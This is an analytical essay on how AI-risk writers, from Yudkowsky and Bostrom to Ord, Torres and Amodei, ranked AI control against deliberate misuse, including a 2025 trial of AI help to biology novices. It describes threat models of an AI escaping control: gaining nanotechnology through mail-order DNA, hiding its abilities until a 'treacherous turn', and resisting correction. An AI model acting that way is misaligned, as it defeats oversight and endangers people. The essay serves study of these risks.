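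He illustrated technical failure with a story about the US Army, which he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks in a forest from photographs of empty forest. The network correctly classified all the photographs they had held back, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

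Yudkowsky saw the same flaw in a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who later criticized Kurzweil for neglecting AI. Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then making human happiness their basic motive. While such a machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing things people like, so the design seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it might get the same signal by filling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the tank story didn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, and that he had already replaced the proposal with one in which machines learn what happiness is from people's expressions of agreement. The newer proposal gives people more opportunities to correct the machine, but Yudkowsky was mainly worried about a later stage, when a machine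 more intelligent than its programmers could resist correction.

Yudkowsky took his example of philosophical failure from politics. He pointed out that the first communists were idealists who had no Soviet Russia to warn them, and wrote that the people responsible for huge catastrophes "need not be evil, nor even unusually stupid". He imagined a programmer who builds an AI to bring about a favourite political system, such as communism or libertarianism. Because the programmer has given the AI a fixed means instead of an end, it would carry on with the system even if the system made people miserable.

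That programmer closely resembles the small group in Bostrom's 2002 paper that uses the first superintelligence to impose its mistaken beliefs on everyone. Bostrom had treated this as a danger from people with too much power, while Yudkowsky treated it as a design error. Some of what could have counted as misuse was thus reclassified as a mistake, although nobody had argued that it was now less likely.

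### Nanotechnology as the machine's tool

In 2002, writers on technology risk thought a terrorist or a general was most likely to destroy the world with molecular nanotechnology, whereas Yudkowsky, in his chapter, thought the AI itself was.

He was answering the objection that a mind in a computer can't do much harm, however fast it thinks, because it has to wait for slow human hands. He calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. It would have plenty of time to look for a faster way to act on the physical world, and he gave an example of how it might succeed.

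In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI first learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design new ones. It e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order and ship it by courier. It then uses payment, blackmail or a trick to get someone to mix the contents of the vials. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions, perhaps sent as sound from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker. This machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week, and assumed that a smarter mind than his would find a faster way. He wrote that the AI could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and that it could use the atoms in people's bodies without hating anyone.

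Much of this was familiar from the debate about Joy. George Dyson had written in 2000 that people could order DNA by telephone, and an early version of Merkle's broadcast architecture had used sound to control its machines. But the person who orders the DNA, who is the killer in Joy's argument, may here not know what he is helping to make.

In his 2002 ranking, Bostrom assumed that people would eventually build assemblers. Yudkowsky's example requires only that assemblers are possible and that a superintelligence can work out how to build them, which makes the danger less dependent on progress by human engineers. If Richard Smalley was right about the chemistry, even a superintelligence couldn't build them. But Yudkowsky allowed that there might be other ways to act quickly on a large scale, so his argument didn't depend on assemblers.

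Yudkowsky's example also changed how people would classify the deaths. Replicators that consume the biosphere kill the same number of people whoever releases them, but if an AI releases them, the disaster counts as one caused by AI. Someone who found the example convincing could have moved part of the risk from nanotechnology to AI without changing his estimate of the total.

Yudkowsky still wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, for much the same reason as in 2001, but he had a new worry about nanotechnology coming first. In his scenario, a well-meaning group of governments develops nanotechnology, prevents accidents and, with much greater difficulty, sets up defences against malicious replicators. Extremely powerful computers, one of the easiest and safest-looking uses of nanotechnology, then become widely available. Somebody uses one to produce an AI by brute force, without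 understanding it, and everyone dies even though the defences against terrorists have worked.

Yudkowsky joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Taken literally, this means the minimum would fall from 160 to 130 in 45 years, raising the share of people who are clever enough from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 44. Joy had also warned that more people would become capable of great harm, but he worried that a few of them would be murderers, while Yudkowsky mostly worried that they would be careless.

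In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a similar scenario in which an AI hides its abilities while it prepares, then attacks with nerve gas or mosquito-like robots made in tiny factories it has secretly placed around the world. Drexler had warned in 1986 that a state with assemblers could rapidly build an arsenal, and in Bostrom's scenario the AI builds one for itself.

Yet Bostrom still listed the older danger. In his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*, he named engineered viruses, nanotechnological weapons and superintelligent machines together, citing Yudkowsky's chapter for the machines. He imagined a virus that spreads like influenza and kills like HIV, and thought nanotechnological weapons might be far more destructive than hydrogen bombs. In *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), he again listed "nanotechnology weaponry" with synthetic biology and superintelligence, without ranking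 the three.

### Counting the loss of the future

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), a journal article, made the fullest moral case for concentrating on extinction. It used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was much greater, because only the second also prevents all the lives that might have followed.

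Bostrom estimated how many future lives there could be. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10^9 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^16 lives. He considered this his most conservative estimate, since it leaves out people living in space and minds running on computers.

The article doesn't apply this figure of 10^16 lives to terrorism, but an example shows how it would affect the ranking. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a deliberate plague that kills 99% of the 7 billion people alive in 2013, and that the survivors are certain to recover. The expected loss is about 3.5 billion lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 10^16 × 10^−6, or 10 billion lives. By this reckoning, the one-in-a-million chance of extinction is nearly three times as bad as the 50% chance of the plague.

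But the result holds only if the survivors are almost certain to recover. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they never will, the plague carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of permanently ruining humanity's future, fifty times the other risk. Bostrom thought that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk than for the lives themselves, though he didn't know whether that effect would be good or bad. His threshold is therefore a weak reason to ignore a catastrophe that kills billions, but a fairly strong reason to give little weight to ordinary terrorism.

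Bostrom came close to recommending this in a footnote. He worried that governments might use speculative risks to justify oppressive security measures. He suggested that one way to avoid this was for people to keep their total concern about risk roughly constant but shift more of it to existential risks, worrying less about things like a terrorist attack that kills a few thousand people, about as many as died on September 11, 2001. He also warned that new research money might go to relatively minor risks that established fields found easier to study, and much of it to catastrophes that posed little or no existential risk.

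Bostrom included "future advances in synthetic biology" among the areas he considered far more important, along with superintelligence, molecular nanotechnology and totalitarianism. The article also generalises Joy's argument to any discovery that gives a great many individuals immense destructive power and leaves no effective defence. So Bostrom had not dismissed misuse just before he published a book that focused mostly on another subject.

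### The two agency problems in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book gave the control problem its most systematic treatment up to that time. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the book's main argument rests on three claims: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, high intelligence doesn't guarantee benevolence, and almost any goal would give a machine a reason to acquire more resources. Such a machine could easily destroy people, since they are made of resources and need resources to live.

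Bostrom considered whether careful programmers could prevent this. If they tell a machine to make people smile, it might paralyse everyone's face in a permanent grin. If they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Limiting the machine's task may not help either. A machine told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it might keep making more, or build enormous computers to check its count. Bostrom called such outcomes "malignant" failures because of their results, although the programmers in these examples are trying to do something harmless.

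He also explained why tests might not reveal the problem. A machine with bad goals could realize that its makers would shut it down if they knew, and behave well until it was too powerful to stop. He called the later change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". The IEET commentary describes this argument as hard to rebut, but argues that accepting it has a considerable drawback, because good behaviour is then no longer very reassuring and it becomes hard to see what evidence could show that a machine is safe.

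Bostrom introduced the control problem by comparing two conflicts of interest. Economists speak of an agency problem when a "principal" can't be sure that the "agent" it appoints will act on its behalf. In the first conflict, a government or company running an AI project might pay scientists and programmers who have their own aims or want to sabotage the work. Bostrom thought this could be serious but was familiar, since employers already deal with disloyal staff by checking their backgrounds, recording every change to the software and appointing independent auditors. The risk arises mostly while people are building the machine.

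The conflict between the project and its finished machine was new, because people had never supervised an agent far more intelligent than themselves. The usual methods of supervision rely on the agent not being much cleverer than the auditor. The danger is greatest once the machine is running, when it may be too late to correct a mistake. Bostrom reserved the name "control problem" for this conflict and spent much of the rest of the book on possible solutions.

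The comparison is useful, but it leaves out the worst kind of misuse. It describes both conflicts from the point of view of the sponsor, who wants loyal programmers and a loyal machine. If the sponsor is a dictator who gets both, he has no agency problem, and everyone else is in great danger. Background checks would make this worse by helping him remove any programmer willing to sabotage the project for good reasons.

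Bostrom discussed such sponsors elsewhere in the book. He wrote that an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions, could give its operator overwhelming power, which the operator might not use for the common good. In the chapter on choosing a machine's values, he favoured Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolating what humanity as a whole would want, which gives the programmers no special say. Near the end, he proposed that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and suggested that companies could promise in advance to share any enormous profits. He also discussed races between rival projects, but his main worry there was that competitors would neglect safety.

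These passages are short and scattered. None of the book's fifteen chapters is about misuse, while the control problem has its own chapter and takes up most of several others. Bostrom spent many pages on how a machine might get around its instructions, but only a few on what would happen if it followed a tyrant's instructions perfectly. A decent sponsor might adopt his proposal about the common good, but he offered little to counter a sponsor who refused.

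### Testing the reasons for the order

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought an AI's abilities might rise so quickly that a single system would end up in charge. Yudkowsky compared this rise to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly more than one other atom to split, and dies out if it causes slightly less than one. Yudkowsky thought improvements to an AI might work the same way, with a huge difference between an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements and one that leads to 1.0006.

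In the first case, one improvement leads to a total of

1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994^2 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

improvements, counting the original, and then progress stops unless people add more. In the second case there is no limit, and the number of new improvements doubles about every 1,156 rounds.

This makes a sudden change plausible, but how sudden depends on the length of a round. The doubling time is about 19 minutes if each round takes a second, and more than three years if it takes a day. The ratio might also fall below one again once the AI had made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky had other evidence for a jump, such as human brains being only about three times the size of chimpanzees'. He thought large jumps were likely but refused to give a narrow estimate, and he wanted a plan that would also be acceptable if progress was slow.

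A sudden jump makes some kinds of misuse much less important than others. Joy's lone killer hardly matters if one system soon controls everything, because he would have to act before it did. But if that system obeys its owners, their intentions matter more than anyone's ever have. The jump reduces the number of dangerous people from perhaps a million to a handful, each with far more power. Bostrom gave one reason to worry less about this handful. People with a decisive advantage may hesitate to use it because they are cautious, satisfied with what they have or divided among themselves, much as the United States didn't conquer the world when it alone had nuclear weapons. A machine might have no such hesitation. But human restraint may also depend on who has the advantage, and Stalin might have used a nuclear monopoly differently.

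If progress is slow, many AIs may exist at once. Yudkowsky thought a friendly majority might then protect people from the rest, provided that no single AI could cause a global catastrophe. He said little about how this protection would work, because he considered slow progress less likely and thought people could switch to a suitable strategy if it happened.

Another reason to rank the control problem above misuse was that anyone who wanted to misuse a superintelligence would first need one that obeyed him, as Yudkowsky had argued about al-Qaeda in 2004. The obvious objection is that someone can, much earlier, misuse a weaker AI that is capable enough to do harm but not to resist its owner.

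Another reason is that most misuse would leave survivors and so fall short of existential risk. This is a fair point about nerve gas, and probably about most engineered viruses. But it doesn't apply to replicators that consume the biosphere, or to a tyrant whose superintelligence keeps him in power forever. Bostrom counted both as existential risks in 2002.

The last reason is that researchers had neglected the problem. Yudkowsky searched the technical literature and found mostly short, unconnected papers whose only common reference was Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed language, creativity and self-improvement among its topics but didn't mention safety. Fifty years later, he wrote, most researchers still didn't realize that anything was missing, though he noted that a standard textbook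 by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig was an exception. He suspected that decades of broken promises had made it embarrassing to talk about human-level AI, because anyone who worked on making it safe seemed to be claiming they could build it.

In 2006 an extra million dollars would barely have changed the American biodefence budget, but it could probably have paid for most of the people working on Friendly AI. A donor who thought an engineered plague was more likely to cause extinction could still reasonably have given the money to AI work. Outsiders, however, could not have told him apart from a donor who thought AI was the greater danger. If enough donors and researchers choose AI because their contribution would make more difference there, newcomers may conclude that the experts consider misuse unimportant.

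Organizations also made the emphasis last longer. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the Singularity Institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly make themselves smarter. The institute no longer treated nanowar as its deadline. In 2013, Bostrom listed organizations that readers of his FAQ could support. Some worked on existential risk in general, but only this institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, specialized in a single technology, and none specialized in biology.

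By 2020, neglect was a weaker reason to prioritise the control problem. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and he and others founded OpenAI at the end of that year. The control problem still received far less money than biodefence, but researchers could no longer say that hardly anyone had heard of it.

### What the writers said at the time

Some of these reasons are clearer in the texts than others. Yudkowsky had stated three of them by 2006: that few people want to destroy the world, that one AI might quickly surpass all others, and that almost nobody was working on its goals. He had made the point about obedience in 2004. The claim about survivors is partly a reconstruction. Bostrom argued in 2013 that extinction is vastly worse than a catastrophe with survivors, but he didn't conclude that engineered pandemics could safely be ranked low, and he kept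 synthetic biology on his list.

The decline of nanotechnology may explain why later readers didn't take up the subject of misuse, since its most feared form depended on assemblers that never arrived. But it doesn't explain the change in Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's writing very well. Yudkowsky relied on molecular nanotechnology in his main example, and Bostrom named it directly after superintelligence in his 2013 list of important research areas. Neither wrote that he had lowered his estimate because assemblers looked distant.

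Yudkowsky had made the machine's goals the first concern while AI was still widely considered a disappointment, years before the rapid progress in machine learning that began around 2012. That progress therefore did not start the change in priorities, though it probably helped *Superintelligence* find so many readers.

### Ord's estimates and the comparison with 2002

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. The largest risk was "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at about 1 in 10, compared with about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He thought there was roughly an even chance that machines would surpass people at almost every task within the century, which implies about a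 1 in 5 chance of an AI catastrophe if they do.

The table compares these figures with Bostrom's ranking of 2002 and the median answers in the 2008 Oxford survey.

| Danger | Bostrom, 2002: rank among causes of extinction | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: extinction before 2100 | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent or unaligned AI | 4th | 5% | 10% (1 in 10) |
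| Engineered pandemics | 5th | 2% | 3% (1 in 30) |
| Nuclear war | 2nd | 1% | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 1st | 5% | No separate figure |

The columns measure different things. Bostrom ranked the dangers but gave no probability for each and no time period. He wrote in *The Future of Humanity* that his 2002 estimate of at least 25% was for "this century", but the original paper gave no such limit, and the estimate covers all existential disasters together. The survey reports the median estimate of people at a conference on catastrophes, and covers only human extinction. Ord's figures are his own judgement. They include disasters that people survive but never recover from, and allow for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks.

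These differences matter most for nuclear war. Ord counted more kinds of outcome than the survey did, which should have raised his figure, but it is only a tenth of the survey's. He must have been considerably less worried about nuclear war than the typical respondent in Oxford in 2008. For AI and engineered pandemics, the broader definition could account for some of the increase, so the table isn't good evidence that people had become more afraid of either.

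The ratio between AI and engineered pandemics is more informative because it depends less on the definitions. In 2008 the median for AI was 2.5 times the median for engineered pandemics, and in 2020 Ord's figure for AI was 3 times his figure for engineered pandemics. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so the difference between these ratios means very little. AI was also one place above engineered disease in 2002. Engineered pandemics therefore didn't fall much relative to AI in these eighteen years, at least among people who were thinking about extinction. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology did fall, from first place in 2002 and joint first in 2008 to no separate figure in 2020, though Ord still discussed it among other risks.

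None of the columns covers misuse alone. The survey, Bostrom's list and Ord's odds all group a terrorist's virus with a laboratory leak. Ord's AI figure is for unaligned AI, so it excludes a machine that does what a tyrant wants, which the survey's figure includes. Ord discussed lasting tyranny separately but gave no figure for AI misuse.

Ord gave engineered pandemics the second-highest odds of any danger he named, more than thirty times those of nuclear war. One of his reasons, which would have been familiar to Joy, was that students were using two of the main recent breakthroughs in genetic engineering in science competitions within about two years of their invention. These were the editing tool CRISPR and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

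## The return of Joy's argument, 2016 to 2026

Ord's example of the students shows how quickly a powerful tool can spread, but not how many of the people who get it would want to kill anyone. Four years earlier, in *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, had complained that hardly anybody studied that second question. Torres argued that scholars of existential risk had described dangerous technologies in detail but mentioned the people who might misuse them only in passing, as "psychopaths", "hate groups" or "terrorists". Bostrom's 2002 paper is a fair example. IEET (2016), which published Torres's paper, compared the mistake to examining a gun pointed at your head and ignoring the person holding it.

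### Torres on who would press the button

Torres asked who would press a doomsday button if everyone had access to one. Someone who wanted human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. This rules out most of the enemies governments worry about. North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change the world and go on living in it, and even a suicide bomber usually dies for a group he hopes will survive. Permanently wrecking civilization is a less demanding aim, because the attacker could expect to survive it.

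The table gives the five kinds of agent that Torres thought might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose.

| Agent | Torres's example | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A machine that makes paperclips | Kill everyone in pursuit of another goal |
| People with private grievances | The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 | Kill everyone, including themselves |
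| Ecoterrorists | James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 | Sterilize humanity to save other species |
| Apocalyptic religious groups | Aum Shinrikyo | Start a war that they believe must end the world |
| Rogue states | North Korea | Impose a permanent tyranny |

Torres's evidence consists of case histories. At Columbine, the attackers' main bombs could have killed all 488 people in the school cafeteria if they had exploded. Torres asked whether the two attackers would have pressed a doomsday button, and thought the plausible answer was yes. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a welder who had lost a zoning dispute, spent more than two hours demolishing buildings in his Colorado town with an armoured bulldozer, then shot himself. Nobody else died, and Torres took him as a model of someone who might want to destroy civilization without killing people.

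These are guesses about what particular people would have done with a weapon they never had. Torres conceded that no notable group has ever wanted to kill everyone including its own members. Aum Shinrikyo expected its followers to survive, and the 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 did not attack anyone else. Torres also expected readers to object that the cases were anecdotal, and answered that if one person can destroy the world, the rare cases are the ones to study. That is reasonable, but rare cases show only that the chance of an attack is above zero. In the earlier illustration with a million capable people, the yearly risk is 63% if each person's chance of attacking is one in a million and 0.01% if it is one in ten billion, and Torres offered no way to tell which is closer to the truth.

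The best reply is that anyone can press a button in a moment of rage, whereas making a plague would take months of careful work. The Columbine attackers were patient enough to build 99 improvised bombs, but they lacked the skill to make the largest ones explode. Their failure suggests that lack of skill among attackers has protected people at least as much as a shortage of would-be murderers has.

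*The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes nearly the opposite view, that once many people have a dangerous technology, only their number matters, not their exact motives. This is close to Joy's position. The argument holds if people who gain access later are about as dangerous as those who had it first.

Torres didn't think misuse should come first. They agreed that superintelligence was the greatest long-term threat, and thought that many more people might cause a catastrophe by mistake than on purpose. But they complained that the field had neglected half of the problem. In a later reassessment, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres also asked who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened. Luke Kemp had taken this approach in "Agents of Doom", mainly blaming the powerful governments and companies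 that create the dangers. Torres wanted to combine Kemp's approach with their own.

### Bostrom's easy nukes

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) called the people Torres was describing the "apocalyptic residual". It compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thought they had avoided a black one only by luck.

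Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret further. If he convinced President Roosevelt, the government might close every university physics department. The dismissed physicists would then try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly. Scientists in other countries would make the same discovery anyway. In what Bostrom called the optimistic scenario,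 governments might eventually confiscate glass and execute people who hid it, and many cities would still be destroyed.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the police can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and states can't reliably cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have the usual wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom called "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He took the same position in a popular version, Aeon's *None of our technologies has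 managed to destroy humanity yet*.

The example shows that Joy's argument can work without the self-copying weapons he feared. A glass-and-metal bomb explodes only once and could destroy only a city, but civilization would still be in danger because hundreds of people might each set one off. For Bostrom, therefore, the harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions, civilization would probably last only a few years.

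Bostrom believed in the apocalyptic residual because he thought that in a large enough population, somebody will do almost anything, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. This is a more general version of Joy's premise about malice, and like Joy, Bostrom put no number on it. If the residual is large, reducing it helps little. Suppose that on average ten people a year, acting independently, would each devastate civilization. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 99.995%. Preventing half the attacks lowers it only to 99.3%.

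### What changed between Bostrom's two papers

The discussion of malicious individuals in the 2002 paper concentrated on nanotechnology, but the leading case in the 2019 paper was biology. According to its summary, do-it-yourself tools might let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions.

Bostrom also separated two dangers that he had put under one entry in 2002. The first comes from terrorists, and it arises when a great many people can cause mass destruction, because only a tiny fraction of them would want to. The second arises when even a few states have a strong reason to cause such destruction, such as the chance to disarm a rival by striking first.

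He also counted smaller disasters. By "devastation" he meant anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people in 2019) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He included these smaller disasters because he was asking when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic measures, and people who dislike surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

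This threshold considerably affects how misuse ranks. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median risk estimate for AI was higher than the one for engineered pandemics when the question was about extinction, but half as high when it was about a billion deaths. Someone who accepted those medians and adopted the 2019 threshold would rank engineered pandemics above AI, though the survey's pandemic figure includes accidents as well as misuse.

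### Surveillance as the remedy

Bostrom considered general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising". Stopping all technological development would mean ending invention nearly everywhere, and he counted the resulting stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He saw more promise in narrow limits in biology, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories and licences for amateurs. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine.

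These measures protect people only from dangers that somebody has already thought of. Bostrom wrote that a general defence against inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before anyone made the invention. An early draft described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" watch what the tags record. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum discussion of the draft, includes a comment that this was clearly an extreme hypothetical but that people would report it as a recommendation. Bostrom did say that people should weigh other considerations before drawing firm conclusions about policy. But the idea was more than an illustration, because the published summary says that general protection would require such surveillance.

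In 2013 Bostrom had worried that governments might use speculative risks to justify oppressive security measures. His 2019 paper gives them a strong justification for such measures. In 2002 he had proposed close monitoring only until defences against nanotechnology were ready. He now allowed that some inventions may never have a defence, in which case the monitoring would presumably be permanent. A government that can watch everyone constantly is also well placed to become the repressive world regime he had listed among the existential risks he called "shrieks". Joy's essay contains the same conflict between the danger of too many people being able to kill and the danger of a small group ruling everyone else.

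The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the problem was growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he noted that many people in technology claimed small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes and computer hacking, but he had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. He also repeated the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". The lack of data is a good objection to the claim that the danger is already rising steadily. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, because his black ball would be a sudden discovery. Statistics on terrorism from before 1933 would not have predicted easy nukes. But no quiet period, however long, could be strong evidence against such a hypothesis, while the surveillance would have real drawbacks from the first day.

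### Amodei's use of Joy

In January 2026, Dario Amodei revived Joy's argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, crediting Joy by name and applying the argument to the misuse of AI. The essay set out the dangers he expected from AI systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds such systems, so he has an interest in how people see them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

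Amodei read Joy's essay when it came out and later wrote that it had a "profound impact" on him. He quoted a long passage from it and took the title of his section on terrorism, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy's phrase about extreme individuals. In a note he called the issues Joy raised "surprisingly prescient", but he found Joy too pessimistic and did not accept broad relinquishment as the answer.

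Amodei also shortened the passage, and one sentence he cut was Joy's claim that knowledge alone would enable people to use the new technologies. His argument is stronger without it. He pointed out that genomes are freely available but a great deal of practical know-how isn't. He feared that an AI could supply the know-how by guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

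Amodei argued that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, a point Joy had not considered. A person who can make a plague today probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character and a promising career to lose, and such people rarely want to commit mass murder. He acknowledged exceptions, such as Kaczynski and probably Bruce Ivins. But even Aum Shinrikyo, whose member Seiichi Endo had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried and failed to make weapons from anthrax and Ebola. A capable AI would break the correlation by giving "the disturbed loner" an expert's ability.

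As an invented example, suppose 100,000 experts could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-100-million chance of doing so in a given year. The total yearly risk is 0.1%. Then suppose AI gives ten million other people the means to try. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The number of people who would succeed if they tried only doubles, to 200,000, but the yearly risk rises to about 9.6%, because the newcomers are a hundred times as likely to try. So if Amodei is right about motives, the reply that only the number of people matters is wrong.

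Amodei thought the best objection was that people who could carry out a biological attack might not bother. An attacker might infect himself, the work needs patience that most disturbed people lack, and a germ doesn't suit the military fantasies that many killers have. He also noted that mass murderers tend to copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, with no new technology to explain the change. But he considered all this "very flimsy protection", because the methods that killers copy can change, and the hijackers of September 11 showed that ideological terrorists can be extremely patient. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it became widely possible, but across millions of people and a few years, he saw a serious risk of one that killed millions.

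His remedies were closer to Kurzweil's than to Joy's. He wanted companies to train their models to refuse such requests and to run separate filters that detect and block dangerous answers. These filters account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he expected laws to be necessary partly because a competitor could save money by leaving them out. He also wanted companies that sell DNA to check their orders. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, the genome Kurzweil and Joy had wanted withdrawn in 2005. But he was much less hopeful than Kurzweil about defences after an attack, because a germ spreads by itself while people have to organize tests, vaccines and treatment for everyone very quickly.

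### Testing whether knowledge is enough

Joy's claim about knowledge went almost untested for a quarter of a century. The best evidence now comes from a randomized trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters. The rest had only the internet. Everyone had the same equipped laboratory and four hours of training in using AI, but nobody taught them the biology.

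Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is too small to support any conclusion, including that AI made people worse. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

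They also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards. It suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Amodei had written that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial is compatible with a doubling but is some evidence against a tripling, though the two sets of tests may have measured different things.

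Other results also suggested that AI helped a little. People with AI were more likely to reach each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they finished one task about six days sooner. With more time, they might have completed more of the work. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which makes sense if much of the skill is easier to learn by watching someone.

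The group without AI is at least as relevant to Joy's claim. Its members could read or watch nearly everything online and had a laboratory and supplies that a real attacker would have to obtain, yet more than nine in ten failed. So knowledge alone wasn't enough for most people, at least within eight weeks.

Joy could fairly reply that his argument didn't depend on most people succeeding. Nine of the 153 participants, about 6%, completed the central tasks after at most 156 hours in the laboratory, and the same share of a large population would be many people. But the tasks were separate and partly simplified, and Hong and colleagues warned that their results don't show that a novice could carry out a complete project or set up a laboratory.

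They also warned against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that newer AI could do. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with them, so developers' own judgements are the main substitute. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI models were probably nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, to produce a biological weapon from start to finish. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 and several later models under stricter protections because of its own measurements. Amodei's judgement is a company's assessment of its own products. But it concerns people without specialist training, so if it is right, it supports Joy's worry about individuals more directly than the trial does.

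### Whether the machine still comes first

Amodei listed "autonomy risks", roughly the control problem, before misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power. He didn't explicitly say that the first danger was greater than the second. His section on terrorism begins by supposing that people have solved the control problem and AI does what they want, so he may have put autonomy risks first partly because the later section depends on that assumption.

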